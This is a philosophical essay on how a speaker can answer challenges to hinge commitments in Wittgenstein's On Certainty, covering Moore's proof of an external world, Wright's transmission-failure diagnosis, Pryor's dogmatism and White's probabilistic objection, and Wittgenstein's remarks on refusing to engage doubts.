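# Answering challenges to one's hinges: assertion, refusal, explanation, combat and persuasion

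## What hinges are and who challenges them

In the theory of knowledge, a hinge is a commitment that a person holds fast while she inquires into other things, and that she depends on when she doubts or gives reasons. Examples are that she has two hands and that the earth existed long before she was born. The term comes from the last notes of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951), and many philosophers now write "hinge commitment" instead. Hinges rarely come up in conversation, since hardly anyone disputes them. If a listener questions an ordinary claim, the speaker can offer something better known in its support, but she has nothing better known to offer for a hinge, and it is not obvious what she should say instead.

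### The origin of *On Certainty*

Wittgenstein's notes began as a response to the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore. In "A Defence of Common Sense" (1925), Moore listed things he claimed to know for certain, including that the earth had existed for a long time before his birth and that he had never been far from its surface. Wittgenstein once told Moore that this was his best article. In "Proof of an External World" (1939), Moore held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and took this to prove that things exist outside our minds.

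In July 1949 Wittgenstein sailed to the United States to stay with his former pupil Norman Malcolm, and they discussed both papers at length. He came home ill in October, and in November a doctor diagnosed cancer. He wrote remarks on knowledge, doubt and certainty on loose sheets and in notebooks from about then until 27 April 1951, two days before he died, except for about six months when hormone treatment left him unable to think clearly. His literary executors G. E. M. Anscombe and G. H. von Wright numbered the remarks from §1 to §676 and published them as Wittgenstein (1969), *On Certainty*.

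Anscombe and von Wright's preface correctly describes the text as first-draft material, but wrongly says that Wittgenstein had marked it off from his other work as a single sustained treatment. P. M. S. Hacker goes through the manuscripts in the introduction to his new edition and translation, Wittgenstein (2025), *On Certainty*, and finds that Anscombe selected remarks that suited her idea of a treatise on certainty. She left out, for instance, remarks from the same weeks on how certain we can be of other people's feelings. The book therefore contains no official definition of a hinge, and readers have to assemble one from remarks that Wittgenstein wrote up to a year apart and never revised.

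### What makes a commitment a hinge

The earliest piece is §94, from 1950. Wittgenstein says there that his world-picture is "the inherited background against which I distinguish between true and false", and that he did not get it by satisfying himself that it was correct. A child takes in such a background along with the things adults teach her. When someone tells her that a man climbed a certain mountain long ago, she also takes in that the mountain has been there all that time (§143). In §151 Wittgenstein says that Moore does not *know* the things on his list, though they stand fast for him as they do for everyone else, and that regarding them as solid "is part of our method of doubt and enquiry".

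The hinge metaphor does not appear until March 1951. Wittgenstein writes in §341 that our questions and doubts depend on the fact that some propositions are exempt from doubt, "as it were like hinges on which those turn". He adds in §342 that this exemption belongs to the logic of scientific investigation. In §343 he denies that hinges are stopgaps we accept because life is too short to look into everything. If I want the door to turn, he says, "the hinges must stay put".

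So a hinge is a hinge because of the job it does. People ask and settle other questions with its help, and while they do so they leave it alone. Here are three that differ a good deal:

- "I have two hands." In normal circumstances nobody makes sure of this. If a blind man asked Wittgenstein whether he had two hands, he would not look down before answering (§125).
- "The earth existed long before my birth." A historian who finds a different date for a battle in a recognised work will correct herself (§66). She cannot look up in the same way whether there was an earth at the time, because a doubt about that is a doubt about all historical evidence at once (§188). Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard (2024), in *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, quote Malcolm's record of a conversation in which Wittgenstein asked what evidence against it there could be, and suggested: "A document?"
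- "12 × 12 = 144." In §655, written three days before his death, Wittgenstein says that the mathematical proposition carries an official stamp of incontestability: "Dispute about other things; this is immovable". This is the only kind of proposition that he calls a hinge outright.

In the next remark he denies that stamp to the proposition that his name is L. W., but he grants in §657 that the overwhelming evidence for his name gives it a similar buttress. Hinges are therefore not all alike, and a sentence can be a hinge in some circumstances but not in others. If a patient's arms are bandaged after an accident, a doctor can find out by looking whether she has two hands (§23). The same proposition may be something to test at one time and a rule for testing at another (§98).

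Holding a commitment fast also does not guarantee that it is true. One of Wittgenstein's favourite examples was that no one had ever been on the moon. He said, more or less, that "our whole system of physics" forbade him to doubt it (§108). The book was published in 1969, the year of the first moon landing.

### Why the usual answer fails

Grounds are considerations that a speaker offers for a claim and that are at least as certain as the claim itself. To change a doubter's mind, they must be more certain than the claim. If a traveller says that the train leaves at two and her companion wonders whether she is right, she can add that she has just looked it up in a new timetable (§444), which is a better authority than her memory. But if she says that she has two hands, Wittgenstein thinks she can add at most that the circumstances are the ordinary ones (§445).

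Looking at her hands would not help, because her having two hands is, in normal circumstances, as certain as anything she could produce in evidence for it, including the sight of them (§250). If she doubted whether she had hands, she would have no right to trust her eyes on the matter. She might as well test her eyes by finding out whether they show her two hands (§125). One can always *derive* a hinge from other propositions, as one can any proposition, but these "may be no more certain than it is itself" (§1).

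### Four kinds of challenge

A challenge is a speech act in which someone asks for grounds for a commitment, offers a reason against it, or presents a rival commitment. Wittgenstein does not sort challenges, but his examples fall into four kinds, which later discussions often conflate.

The simplest challenge is a request for grounds. Someone who asks "How do you know?" assumes only that there is some way of coming to know such a thing (§40), and offers no argument against the hinge. The book's example is a pupil who keeps interrupting his teacher with doubts about whether things exist, what words mean and whether the earth existed a hundred years ago (§§310–317).

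A sceptical hypothesis describes a situation in which the hinge would be false although everything seemed just as it does now. For example, I might be dreaming, or there might be no physical objects. In the book, the idealist raises this kind of doubt. He grants that for practical purposes one has hands, but says that he means a further doubt behind the practical one (§19). Wittgenstein words the idealist's question as "What right have I not to doubt the existence of my hands?" (§24). Present-day sceptics tend to present the doubt as an argument, which Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard set out in two premises. The first is that we cannot know that the sceptical hypotheses are false. The second is that if we cannot know that, we cannot know anything of substance about the world. The conclusion is that we know nothing of substance about the world.

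Contrary evidence is a different kind of challenge because it would involve striking experiences, whereas no experience could tell the idealist's hypothesis apart from the ordinary view. Wittgenstein imagines people coming into his room and all declaring, with proofs, that he is not in England (§420). He also imagines going up to what he took for a tree while everyone around him says that it never was one (§503), and houses turning to steam and cattle standing on their heads and laughing (§513). In such cases "evidence is facing evidence", and someone has to decide which is to give way (§641).

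Lastly, a challenger may follow a different practice. §92 describes a king whose elders have brought him up to believe that the world began with him, and §609 describes people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. Such challengers have their own way of settling questions and need not have an argument or new evidence. If a speaker offers them grounds, they may not count these as grounds. Philosophers now call a dispute a deep disagreement when the parties hold different hinges and so lack shared standards for settling it.

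The words of a challenge do not always show which kind it is. Someone who doubts that the earth has existed for a hundred years might have a scientific or a philosophical doubt (§259), or perhaps a mystical belief that contradicts no historical fact (§236). Wittgenstein sensibly starts by questioning the man to find out which of Wittgenstein's own convictions he is at odds with (§238), a step that much of the later literature skips.

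### The oracle remarks, §§608–612

The remarks on the oracle are among the most discussed in the book. Writers often quote one or two of them alone, but their order matters. All five date from 23 April 1951, six days before Wittgenstein's death, and they follow a discussion of why we trust physics textbooks and why a court accepts a physicist's word that water boils at about 100°C. In §605 he asks what we should say if the physicist's statement were superstition, no better a guide to a verdict than ordeal by fire.

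In §608 Wittgenstein asks whether it is wrong for him to let the propositions of physics guide his actions, and whether he must say he has no good ground for doing so. He replies by asking whether this isn't precisely what we call a "good ground".

§609 supposes that we meet people who do not see it that way. They consult an oracle instead of the physicist, and we consider them primitive for it. Is it wrong of them to be guided by the oracle? If we call it wrong, he asks, aren't we using our own language-game "as a base from which to *combat* theirs"? (A language-game is a rule-governed practice of speaking and acting, such as reporting or calculating; to combat a rival practice is, roughly, to criticise it by the standards of one's own.)

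In §610 Wittgenstein asks whether we are right or wrong to combat another language-game. He doesn't answer, and says only that people will use all sorts of slogans to support what we do. In §611 he adds that where two principles really do meet that cannot be reconciled, each man declares the other "a fool and heretic".

In §612, Wittgenstein returns to his remark that he would combat the other man and asks whether he wouldn't also give him *reasons*. He answers, "Certainly; but how far do they go?" At the end of reasons comes persuasion, that is, bringing someone to look at things in a new way when shared grounds have run out. He adds in brackets that we should think of what happens when missionaries convert natives.

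The "good ground" of §608 and the "reasons" of §612 are the same German word, *Grund*, which Hacker prefers to translate as "reason" elsewhere in the book. So in §612 Wittgenstein is asking how far the grounds he claimed for physics in §608 will go with people who do not accept them. In §611 he describes what happens if irreconcilable principles *really* meet, without saying that physics and the oracle are such a case.

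### What standing does a hinge have?

Interpreters of Wittgenstein disagree about whether hinges are knowledge, and how a speaker may answer any of these challengers depends partly on who is right. She may say that she knows her hinge if it is knowledge, but otherwise that reply is false or at least misleading.

Danièle Moyal-Sharrock takes the most radical position. In her half of the book with Pritchard, she argues that a hinge is not a proposition, and so is neither true nor false. She takes "The earth existed long before my birth" to express a rule of grammar in Wittgenstein's broad sense, a condition for making sense, even though it looks like a report. People show their certainty in what they do, as when they get up from a chair without checking that they have feet (§148). On her view, a speaker may spell out the hinge, as one spells out a rule for a learner, and may tell the sceptic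 that his words only look like a doubt. But the speaker may not say in a philosophical argument that she knows the hinge, or offer it as a truth she has established. This view gives a good answer to the idealist but a weaker one to the king, since it is hard to see how the speaker could tell him that he is wrong about something.

Duncan Pritchard agrees that we do not know our hinges but thinks that they are propositional, meaning that the speaker is committed to something definite. Her commitment does not rest on reasons and would not respond to them, so it is not the kind of belief that could become knowledge based on reasons. She can therefore state her hinge and say that she is entirely certain of it, while admitting that she has no reason for it. She can add that the sceptic's possibility is what Pritchard calls "unmotivated", meaning that nothing in anyone's life has raised it. Pritchard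 allows that this may leave a person feeling some vertigo.

Crispin Wright gives the speaker more, namely an entitlement to her hinge, which is a right to trust it that she did nothing to earn. She has this right because her inquiries presuppose the hinge, she has no sufficient reason to think it false, and any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions no more secure. She can therefore answer a challenger, "I have no evidence for this, but I have a right to trust it until you give me evidence against it." Contrary evidence matters on this view, as it need not on Moyal-Sharrock's. But a right to trust a hinge may not give her any reason to think it true.

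Annalisa Coliva holds that hinges are part of what rationality consists in. Nobody could collect evidence about physical objects without taking for granted that there are some. The speaker can therefore call her hinge rational even though she has no grounds for it, because giving and asking for grounds already relies on it. Coliva also holds that hinges are judgements and rules at once. Moyal-Sharrock objects that this is paradoxical, and that Wittgenstein says only that the same sentence can play the two roles at different times (§98). The objection has some force as a reading of §98. On Coliva's view, though, a speaker can say that her hinge is true, and can also say "I know", meaning that doubt has no place here (compare §58).

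Penelope Maddy doubts that Wittgenstein held a theory of hinges. In *Wittgenstein on Hinges* (2019), Maddy reads his later work as a conversation between several voices, none of which is simply his own, and attributes the theory to one of them. The sceptic has persuaded that voice that ordinary evidence is worthless, so it looks for another way to protect our certainties. The cure is to go back to ordinary evidence. A speaker who is asked how she knows that this is a hand can reply that she sees it, feels it and can move it about.

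As evidence, Maddy points out that most of the talk of things that "stand fast" comes from 1950, when Wittgenstein was ill and unhappy with his work, and that he was far more pleased with what he wrote in 1951, where signs of hesitation appear ("there is still a mistake even here", §405). This pattern is only suggestive, and she offers her reading as one illuminating option among others. The word "hinge" also comes from the 1951 writing. She describes §§66–299 as a selection from several notebooks with other topics mixed in, whereas on Hacker's newer account §§193–425 are the complete contents of a single notebook.

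Maddy's proposal about what to *say* does not depend on the dating, but it conflicts with §250, where Wittgenstein denies that he can take the sight of his hand as evidence that he has one. She can reply that evidence need not be more certain than what it supports, and that only someone already under the sceptic's influence would ask for more.

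## Replying "I know": Moore's assertion and its limits

A speaker who can offer nothing more certain than her hinge can still state it, or say that she knows it. Both replies are forms of Moorean assertion. Moore's proof of an external world is the best-known case, and philosophers have developed most of their views on such replies by debating it.

### The proof and its three conditions

Moore (1962), in *Proof of an External World*, the reprinted text of his 1939 lecture, takes up Kant's complaint that it is a scandal not to be able to prove that things exist outside us. Moore thought that he could prove it in any number of ways. The simplest runs as follows:

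1. "Here is one hand." (Moore gestures with his right hand.)
2. "And here is another." (He gestures with his left.)
3. So two human hands exist at this moment.
4. A hand is a thing outside our minds, so at least two such things exist.

Moore set three conditions for a rigorous proof and claimed to have met them all. First, the premise must differ from the conclusion, which it does, because two hands could exist without being where he pointed. Second, the conclusion must follow from the premise, which it plainly does. Third, he must know the premise, not merely believe it. Moore gave no argument that he met this third condition. He said that it would be absurd to suggest he did not know the premise, and that one might as well suggest he did not know he was standing up and talking.

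Moore compares his proof to settling a dispute over whether a page contains three misprints. B doubts that it does, so A opens the book and points to each misprint. People accept such proofs every day. But A shows B something that B had not noticed, and B never doubted that he could find out about a page by looking at it. Moore's audience could already see that he had hands, and anyone there who doubted the external world would also have doubted that anyone could learn about it by looking.

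Moore expected many philosophers to remain dissatisfied because he thought they wanted a proof of his premises too. He could sometimes supply one. For example, a listener who suspected that one of his hands was artificial could come up and press it. But he did not believe that anyone could prove such premises in general, because he would first have to prove that he was not dreaming. He said that he had conclusive evidence that he was awake but could not tell his audience what all of it was. He therefore held that he could know things he could not prove, including his premises.

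### Wittgenstein's objections to "I know"

Wright (2002) remarks that everyone who reads Moore's proof for the first time feels that it begs the question. It is harder to say exactly what has gone wrong. Wittgenstein looks for the fault in the words "I know".

Wittgenstein's simplest objection is that saying "I know" does not show that one does. Even an honest speaker may later have to admit that he only thought he knew (§§12–13). That he does know "takes some shewing" (§14), and the word of even the most trustworthy man shows only that he believes he knows (§137). In daily life we do take a trustworthy man's word, but only because we grant that he was able to make sure (§23). Somebody who says that there may be no physical objects does not grant this, so Moore's honesty does not help Moore answer him.

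Wittgenstein adds that people say "I know" when they are ready to give compelling grounds (§243). If Moore had told us that he knew the distance between certain stars, we would want to hear about his investigations (§84). But he had not investigated whether he had hands, and looking at them would not make him any more certain (§245). Wright (2004) explains in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* that if I see my hands on an ordinary day, the sight confirms that my eyes are working, not that I have hands. Wittgenstein suggests that a speaker in this position could say he has an "irreversible belief" that he has two hands. This would tell us that he will let nothing count against the belief, without promising us any grounds for it.

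Wittgenstein's §243 is too strict as a general rule for the verb "know", and he gives a counterexample himself. We say "I know that he is in pain" although we can produce no convincing grounds for it (§563). Moore could also reply that he has grounds and just cannot list them. But the objection does not depend on the general rule. When the question is whether anyone can know such things at all, a person who says "I know" leads his hearers to expect that he can tell them how he knows, and Moore admits that he cannot do so in full.

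Wittgenstein states Moore's mistake most directly in §521, where he says that Moore counters the assertion that one cannot know something by saying "I do know it". Moore has every right to say that he knows there is a tree in front of him, and he may be right (§520). But if his opponents hold that nobody can know such a thing, his assurance is another claim of the kind they reject. If they had said that nobody could *believe* it, "I believe it" would have been a good reply.

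This objection is a little unfair to the proof, whose premise is "Here is one hand", not "I know that here is one hand". Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, also thinks it far from clear that Moore meant the proof as a reply to scepticism. The objection does apply to what Moore says afterwards, when he defends his claim to know the premise.

Suppose a speaker tries Moore's reply on the idealist, who has asked what entitles her not to doubt that she has hands. She holds one up and says, "Here is a hand, so at least one thing exists outside our minds." "I can see that it looks like a hand," he answers. "I asked what entitles you to go by how it looks." "But I *know* it's a hand." "You certainly believe that you know it. How do you know?" "I'm looking at it." "Then we're back at my question," he says, and he is right. She showed him something he could already see, gave him an assurance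 he had no reason to accept, and then relied on her eyesight, which is what he had asked about. She has not lost the argument, since he has not shown that her hinge is false, but she has not answered him either.

### Where assertion is in place

To Wittgenstein, saying "I know that I am now sitting in a chair" for no particular reason seems unjustified and presumptuous. When there is some need to say it, the same statement seems perfectly justified and everyday, although he is "not a jot more certain" of it (§553). So we have to ask what sort of occasion would make it natural to assert a hinge.

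In §264, Wittgenstein imagines that a tribe captures Moore and suspects he has come from somewhere between the earth and the moon. Moore tells them he knows he has not. He can't give them his grounds, because they have fantastic ideas about people's ability to fly and know nothing about physics. Yet Wittgenstein says this would be an occasion for saying that he knows. His captors have a definite suspicion, they may well act on it, and Moore is denying it. They also presumably think a man can tell where he has come from, so his word may count for something with them.

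This is hard to reconcile with §243, since Moore says "I know" without giving compelling grounds. Wittgenstein seems to have noticed, because in the next remark he asks what Moore's statement means beyond "I have never been there, and have compelling grounds for believing that", then observes that one would still have to say what compelling grounds are (§§265–266). Perhaps the best reading is that Moore does have grounds, but not ones this audience would recognise.

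In §667 Wittgenstein imagines a country where people believe that dreamers travel to the moon. He says that he could not tell them he has never been there and then add that he may of course be mistaken. If they asked "Mayn't you be mistaken?", he would have to answer "No". The thought that something might have carried him there in his sleep gives him no right to speak of a possible mistake (§662), because he has no idea how such a thing could happen and nothing suggests that it did.

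Suppose a traveller is staying in a village of this kind. "Were you on the moon last night?" her host asks. "No, I've never been there." "Mightn't you be mistaken? You were asleep." "No, I can't be mistaken about that." "Then you won't want to wash with the ones who came back." "No, thank you," she says. The host may still think she was on the moon, but he now knows that she won't join the washing and that there is no point in asking her what she saw there. He can also tell that if a neighbour claims to have met her there, she will think the neighbour is wrong rather than doubt herself.

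In §668 Wittgenstein asks what practical consequences it has if a speaker gives a piece of information and adds that she can't be mistaken. The hearer may still doubt her. If he trusts her, he will accept the information and also infer from her conviction how she will behave. In the village, the host doesn't accept what she tells him about the moon, but he still infers from her conviction how she will behave.

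She also stakes her credibility on what she says. Wittgenstein imagines a man who gives his name and adds that nobody need trust his word again if he has got it wrong (§571). "I can't be mistaken" is a milder version of this. Saying it does not make the statement true, and Wittgenstein holds that a speaker can have a right to say it even if she is in error (§663). He also wonders whether people always mean it strictly or sometimes exaggerate to persuade (§669).

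A speaker who wants to convince usually has to say more. In §671 Wittgenstein imagines flying to a place where people have at most vague ideas about flying. He tells them that he has just flown in, and they ask whether he might be mistaken. He thinks that insisting he can't be may not convince them, but that describing how the journey went will. His hosts lack information that he can supply. Moore has no such information to give his captors, at least not until he has taught them some physics.

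### Transmission failure

Wright explains what is wrong with Moore's proof without relying on any special feature of the words "I know". In *The Perils of Dogmatism*, Wright lays the reasoning out in three lines, the first of which is the evidence that Moore left unstated:

- **Experience:** It looks and feels to me as if there is a hand in front of my face.
- **Hand:** Here is a hand.
- **World:** There is a material world.

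The speaker's experience supports her belief that here is a hand only if many other things are true, for instance that her eyes are working. Wright calls each of these an authenticity condition. If she doubted one of them, she could not rationally believe that here is a hand on the basis of her experience alone. The existence of a material world is such a condition. Moore's proof is unusual because this condition also follows from its premise, so Moore can present it as his conclusion.

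Wright uses "warrant" for an all-things-considered mandate to believe something. An argument transmits warrant if someone with warrant for its premise can gain new or stronger warrant for its conclusion by working through it. Wright thinks Moore's proof doesn't do this, because Moore's experience gives him warrant for "Here is a hand" only if he already has warrant for believing in a material world. The proof can't give him a warrant he needed at the start. It is still valid, and Moore may well know its premise.

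The same thing happens in more ordinary settings. A visitor to a zoo sees some striped animals and takes them to be zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly disguised mules. But she can't find that out this way, because well-disguised mules would have looked the same to her.

Wright (2025), in *So, Was Moore Basically Right?*, adds a sillier example. Someone wonders whether he has time for another coffee before a session at eleven. The town hall clock shows 10.51. He infers that it is 10.51, notices that this is the time the clock shows, concludes that the clock is accurate, and orders the coffee. His beliefs about the time and the clock support each other, but he had no right to either unless he had some independent reason to trust the clock.

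On Wright's test, an argument of this sort is cogent for someone if she can accept the grounds for its premise while keeping an open mind about its conclusion. Keeping an open mind here means having no opinion, thinking one has no basis for an opinion yet, and being ready to form one if evidence turns up. A teacher with an open mind about whether her apparatus leaked can't announce that her readings confirm the hypothesis. Similarly, Wright thinks a person with an open mind about whether there is a material world can't treat her experience as showing her a hand. This explains why the speaker got nowhere with the idealist, who could have accepted the premise only if he had already given up his question.

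### Pryor: justifying without convincing

James Pryor thinks Moore's argument is better than its reputation. In *What's Wrong with Moore's Argument?* (2004), he holds that the reasoning can give Moore more justification for believing in an external world, and that the argument's weaknesses all concern its power to persuade.

This rests on a view of perception that Pryor calls dogmatism. If it looks to a person as if there is a hand in front of her, she has some immediate justification for believing that there is one, without first needing a reason to believe in a material world. She must only have no reason to think that something is amiss, such as evidence that she is a brain in a vat. Her justification for the premise can then carry over to the conclusion.

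But if she presents the argument to someone who doubts the conclusion, his doubt undermines the support that the experience would otherwise give him for the premise. The argument is then useless to him, although there is nothing wrong with it. The general distinction between being justified and being able to convince a doubter is a good one. A woman who spent the evening alone at home is justified in believing that she did, even if she can't convince a policeman who suspects her.

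*Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025), a course handout on the debate, gives an example that favours Pryor. Someone reads on a piece of paper that his eyesight is good and concludes that it is. He used his eyes to learn about his eyes, but it is hard to see how else he could have learned this. He relied on his eyesight, but that does not mean he needed a prior reason to trust it.

Wright accepts the distinction between justifying and convincing but denies that it explains what is wrong with Moore's proof. On Pryor's account, the proof can't convince the doubter because he is inclined to believe that there is no material world. But a sceptic may claim only that we have no adequate reason to believe there is one. If dogmatism is right, the proof ought to work on a listener who has no view either way, since he has an experience of Moore's hand and no evidence against the material world. Wright's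 impression is that it fails with this listener too. I see no easy reply for Pryor, except that the listener has been taught to distrust his experience in principle, and Wright allows that the proof's failure with such a listener may need a separate diagnosis.

Wright also describes a drug trial in which half the participants have taken a pill that temporarily inverts their colour vision and half a placebo, and nobody knows who has taken which. A participant looks at a wall that seems red to her. She has no more reason to think that her colour vision is faulty than that it is in order, yet she plainly shouldn't conclude that the wall is red. A dogmatist will answer that an even chance of having taken the pill is a reason for doubt, whereas the idealist has given her no such reason. This answer is natural, but the dogmatist must still explain why evenly balanced evidence should spoil her justification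 when a complete lack of evidence, which also leaves her neutral, does not.

### White's calculation

In *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), White uses probabilities to argue against Pryor's dogmatism. If dogmatism is right, a person can look at her hand, conclude that it is a hand, and infer that it is not a plastic replica. White argues that looking should make her less confident, rather than more, that it is not a replica.

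Some illustrative numbers make this clear. Let F be the hypothesis that she has a fake hand, and let E be the fact that it looks to her as if she has a hand. Suppose that before she looks, the probability of F is 0.01. If F is true, E is certain. If F is false, E has a probability of 0.5, since "not a fake hand" also covers the case in which she has no hand there at all. Bayes's theorem then gives:

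P(E) = (0.01 × 1) + (0.99 × 0.5) = 0.505

P(F given E) = (0.01 × 1) / 0.505 ≈ 0.02

So the experience roughly doubles the probability that the hand is fake. A fake hand is supposed to look like a real one, so she should expect this experience if her hand is fake.

If the remaining 0.99 is divided equally between a real hand and no hand, and a real hand is certain to look like one, then seeing a hand raises the probability that she has a real one from 0.495 to about 0.98, because it rules out her having none. It also lowers the probability that she does not have a fake hand from 0.99 to about 0.98. Her experience therefore supports the premise that she has a real hand, but counts slightly against what follows from it, that she does not have a fake one.

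Wright's complaint can also be put in terms of probability. The probability that she has a real hand cannot be higher than the probability that the hand is not fake, since no real hand is fake. She can therefore end up confident that she has a hand only if she was already confident, before she looked, that she did not have a fake one.

The second *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* handout retells White's example of a card game. While Jack is asleep, someone draws one of three cards at random to decide whether to replace his hands with fakes, leave them alone, or cut them off and leave the stumps. When Jack wakes with his arms under the sheets, he should assign a probability of 2/3 to not having fake hands. Then he lifts his arms and sees hands, which rules out the stumps and lowers the probability to 1/2. The arithmetic is correct, but Jack's case does not refute dogmatism by itself. He has an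 excellent reason to suspect a fake, so Pryor's view does not imply that his experience justifies him in believing he has hands.

A fake hand is also a material object, so the calculation does not yet apply to Moore's conclusion. To challenge that conclusion, White's side needs a hypothesis such as "there is no material world, but everything looks to me as if I had hands". This hypothesis also makes the experience certain, so the experience raises the hypothesis's probability, however low it was to begin with.

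Jehle and Weatherson (2012) point out in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty* that the objection, which Stewart Cohen has also pressed, applies to certain reliabilists as well as to Pryor. Reliabilists hold that a belief can be justified because a reliable process produced it. Like Pryor, some of them think that someone can learn from how things look without first having reason to trust her eyes.

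Moretti defends Pryor's side in *In defence of dogmatism*, arguing that the objection treats an experience and the belief that one is having it as equally good evidence, which a dogmatist need not accept. In the calculation, E is the fact that it looks to the speaker as if there is a hand, which is a fact about her mind. According to the dogmatist, the experience itself justifies her, and it presents her with a hand, not with a fact about how things look. The calculation may be correct about what to make of E without settling what the experience justifies.

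This reply has a drawback. Weatherson (2014), in *Probability and Scepticism*, argues that to say we know from experience that we are not brains in vats, we must deny that all updating on evidence is by conditionalisation, the standard rule for changing one's probabilities that the calculation uses. Some philosophers will gladly accept this. But even if Moretti's reply succeeds, it does not help the speaker much in a conversation, because she can't give the idealist her experience. If he asks for her evidence and she says that it looks to her as if there is a hand, she has given him the very fact about her mind to which White's calculation applies.

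### What a speaker can still do by asserting a hinge

So Moore may be justified and yet unable to pass his justification on. How much this matters depends on what the speaker is trying to do, and here it helps to distinguish having a warrant from being in a position to claim one. Wright imagines six-year-old Sophie, who says she knows that her bedroom is untidy and that Tabitha the cat is in her basket. Nobody would criticise her for this, although she could not even formulate the condition that her eyes are reliable.

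An adult who has heard the challenge can't speak as Sophie does. In one of Wright's dialogues, a man says he believes something because it looks that way to him and he has no reason to think his eyes are defective. His questioner supposes that he must consider it reasonable to trust his eyes unless there is evidence against them. The man replies, "I do not need to have a view about that." Wright rightly calls this irresponsible. Once someone has raised the question, the man should either say he trusts his eyes or withdraw his claim. Asserting a hinge is one way to take the stand he refuses to take.

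In his 2024 book *How to Take Skepticism Seriously*, Adam Leite says he thinks the speaker can do more. She knows what dreams are like, and that nobody has the technology to keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it experiences. On Leite's view, she may cite these facts to defend her claim that she is neither dreaming nor in a vat, even though she could not have used them to reach that conclusion from a neutral starting point. Wright replies in his 2025 paper that she can't rationally claim to know any of these things unless she already accepts that her senses show her an external world. Wright is right against the idealist, who asked whether they do. Leite's reply is more useful with a friend who feels uneasy after seeing a film about brains in vats but hasn't really stopped trusting her senses.

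Moore's proof may even help such a friend. Doulas mentions Neta, who argues that the proof can rationally remove a doubt even if it transmits no warrant, and Sosa, who thinks that it might persuade an idealist of Berkeley's kind.

A speaker answering the idealist of *On Certainty* does better to drop "I know", which invites him to ask how she knows. She can say that she has two hands, that she is entirely certain of it, and that she has nothing more certain to show him. This answer proves nothing, but it is honest. She has told him which commitment she is holding fast and that she will go on acting on it, without promising grounds she can't produce. She may also reject a premise of his argument because she is less sure of it than of her hands, or simply dismiss the doubt.

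## Declining the question

Moore accepted philosophers' demand for a proof and tried to give one. A speaker can also refuse, declining to treat the challenge as a question she has to answer. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein describes several people who refuse, and he mostly thinks they are right. But anyone can refuse to answer anything, so a speaker needs a way to tell when refusing is justified.

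### Four ways to refuse

Wittgenstein treats the same doubt in two different ways. In §119 he asks what supports the belief that the table is still there when no one sees it. If anyone doubted this, he suggests, we could "peacefully leave him to doubt it", since it would make no difference at all (§120). In §314 a schoolboy asks whether the table is there when he turns round, but Wittgenstein does not suggest leaving him to his doubt. The boy is the pupil who keeps interrupting in §310, where his teacher tells him to stop because he is holding up the lesson.

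Leaving a doubter alone is sensible only as long as his doubt doesn't affect what he does. In *On Certainty*, a man goes to the station at the right time to fetch a friend, while saying he has no belief that the train will really arrive (§339). Other people say it is merely extremely probable that water over a fire will boil, and Wittgenstein wonders whether they do anything differently from us except talk rather more (§338). Nobody needs to argue with any of these people. But if the man stayed at home and left his friend waiting, somebody should ask him why he doubted the timetable.

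A blunter refusal is "O, rubbish!", which Wittgenstein says one might say to someone who wanted to object to propositions that are beyond doubt (§495). He calls this admonishing the person rather than replying to him. In §138 somebody suggests that our parents and grandparents might all be wrong about whether the earth existed in the last hundred years, and gets the answer "Nonsense!" Wittgenstein asks whether that is an argument or "simply the rejection of an idea".

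One can also refuse in advance. In §577 Wittgenstein says that his knowledge of his own name is absolutely definite, and that he "would refuse to entertain any argument that tried to show the opposite". If someone disputed his name, he would immediately connect it with innumerable things that make it certain (§594). Yet he is uneasy about the refusal, and asks whether "I would refuse" expresses an intention. If it does, he may not carry it out. He has already said that a person who will accept no experience as proof of the opposite has made a decision, and may act against it (§368). He also imagines a higher authority assuring him that he does not know the truth, and having to say "Teach me!" (§578). Refusing in advance is the riskiest of his refusals because it covers arguments he has not heard. It is a separate question whether a speaker may still refuse once a specific argument stands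 unanswered.

### What the pupil learns

Suppose the interrupting pupil is in a history lesson. The teacher says that the Great Fire of London began on 2 September 1666, and the boy asks how we know the date. The teacher answers that Samuel Pepys wrote about it in his diary that day. The boy then asks how we know there was an earth in 1666, and the teacher tells him to stop interrupting and do as he is told. When the boy objects that his other question got an answer, the teacher replies that that one was about the fire, and tells him to find out from Pepys where it started. The boy reads that it started in a baker's house and asks whether Pepys could have got that wrong. The teacher says he could, and asks how the boy would find out. The boy says he would see what other people wrote, and the teacher approves and tells him to do so.

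The boy has learned something about how to ask historical questions, though the teacher has neither told him that the earth existed in 1666 nor given him evidence for it. He can ask whether Pepys made a mistake, because there are other diaries and letters to compare. He can't check whether the earth existed in this way, since anyone who doubts that it did doubts every document too. Wittgenstein likens such a pupil to someone who opens a drawer, doesn't find what he wants, shuts it, and opens it again to see whether the thing is there now (§315). Opening it more often won't help him, because he has not learned to look for things. Children normally learn "what is to be investigated and what not" as they learn language (§472).

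The refusal teaches this only because the teacher answers the boy's other questions. If he had also snapped at the question about the date, the boy would have learned to keep quiet. The refusal is also provisional, since in §310 the teacher says the boy's doubts make no sense "so far". On Wittgenstein's view, doubt comes after belief (§160), and a child who immediately doubted whatever adults taught him would be incapable of learning certain language-games (§283). Showing that the doubts really make no sense would take an argument, which the teacher does not give and does not need in the middle of a lesson.

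### "Rubbish!" and "I know"

In §498 Wittgenstein says it is quite correct for someone to brush aside an attempt to confuse him with doubts at bedrock by saying "Rubbish!", but incorrect for him to defend himself, for instance by saying "I know". He finds this queer. One might have expected the opposite, since "I know" is more polite and at least looks like an answer.

"I know" is a poor reply because it looks like an answer. A speaker who defends herself this way accepts that the doubter has raised an objection she has to meet, and "I know" doesn't meet it, just as it didn't for Moore. If she says "Rubbish!" instead, she doesn't accept that there is an objection to meet.

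Wittgenstein compares declining to answer such a challenge with showing that it has no meaning to say that a game has always been played wrong (§496). Suppose someone tells two chess players that bishops really move along the ranks, and that everybody has got this wrong for centuries. It would be odd for the players to look for evidence that bishops move diagonally, because that is how people play chess and there is nothing further to get right or wrong.

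The comparison suits the multiplication table better than the age of the earth, which does not depend on what historians take for granted. In §497, however, Wittgenstein imagines someone trying to make him doubt by saying that here his memory is deceiving him and there he has not checked thoroughly enough. He says only that *keeping to his certainty* cannot be wrong, because this is just what defines a game. He does not say that what he is certain of cannot be false. So the speaker who says "Rubbish!" may have made a proper move without showing that her hinge is true.

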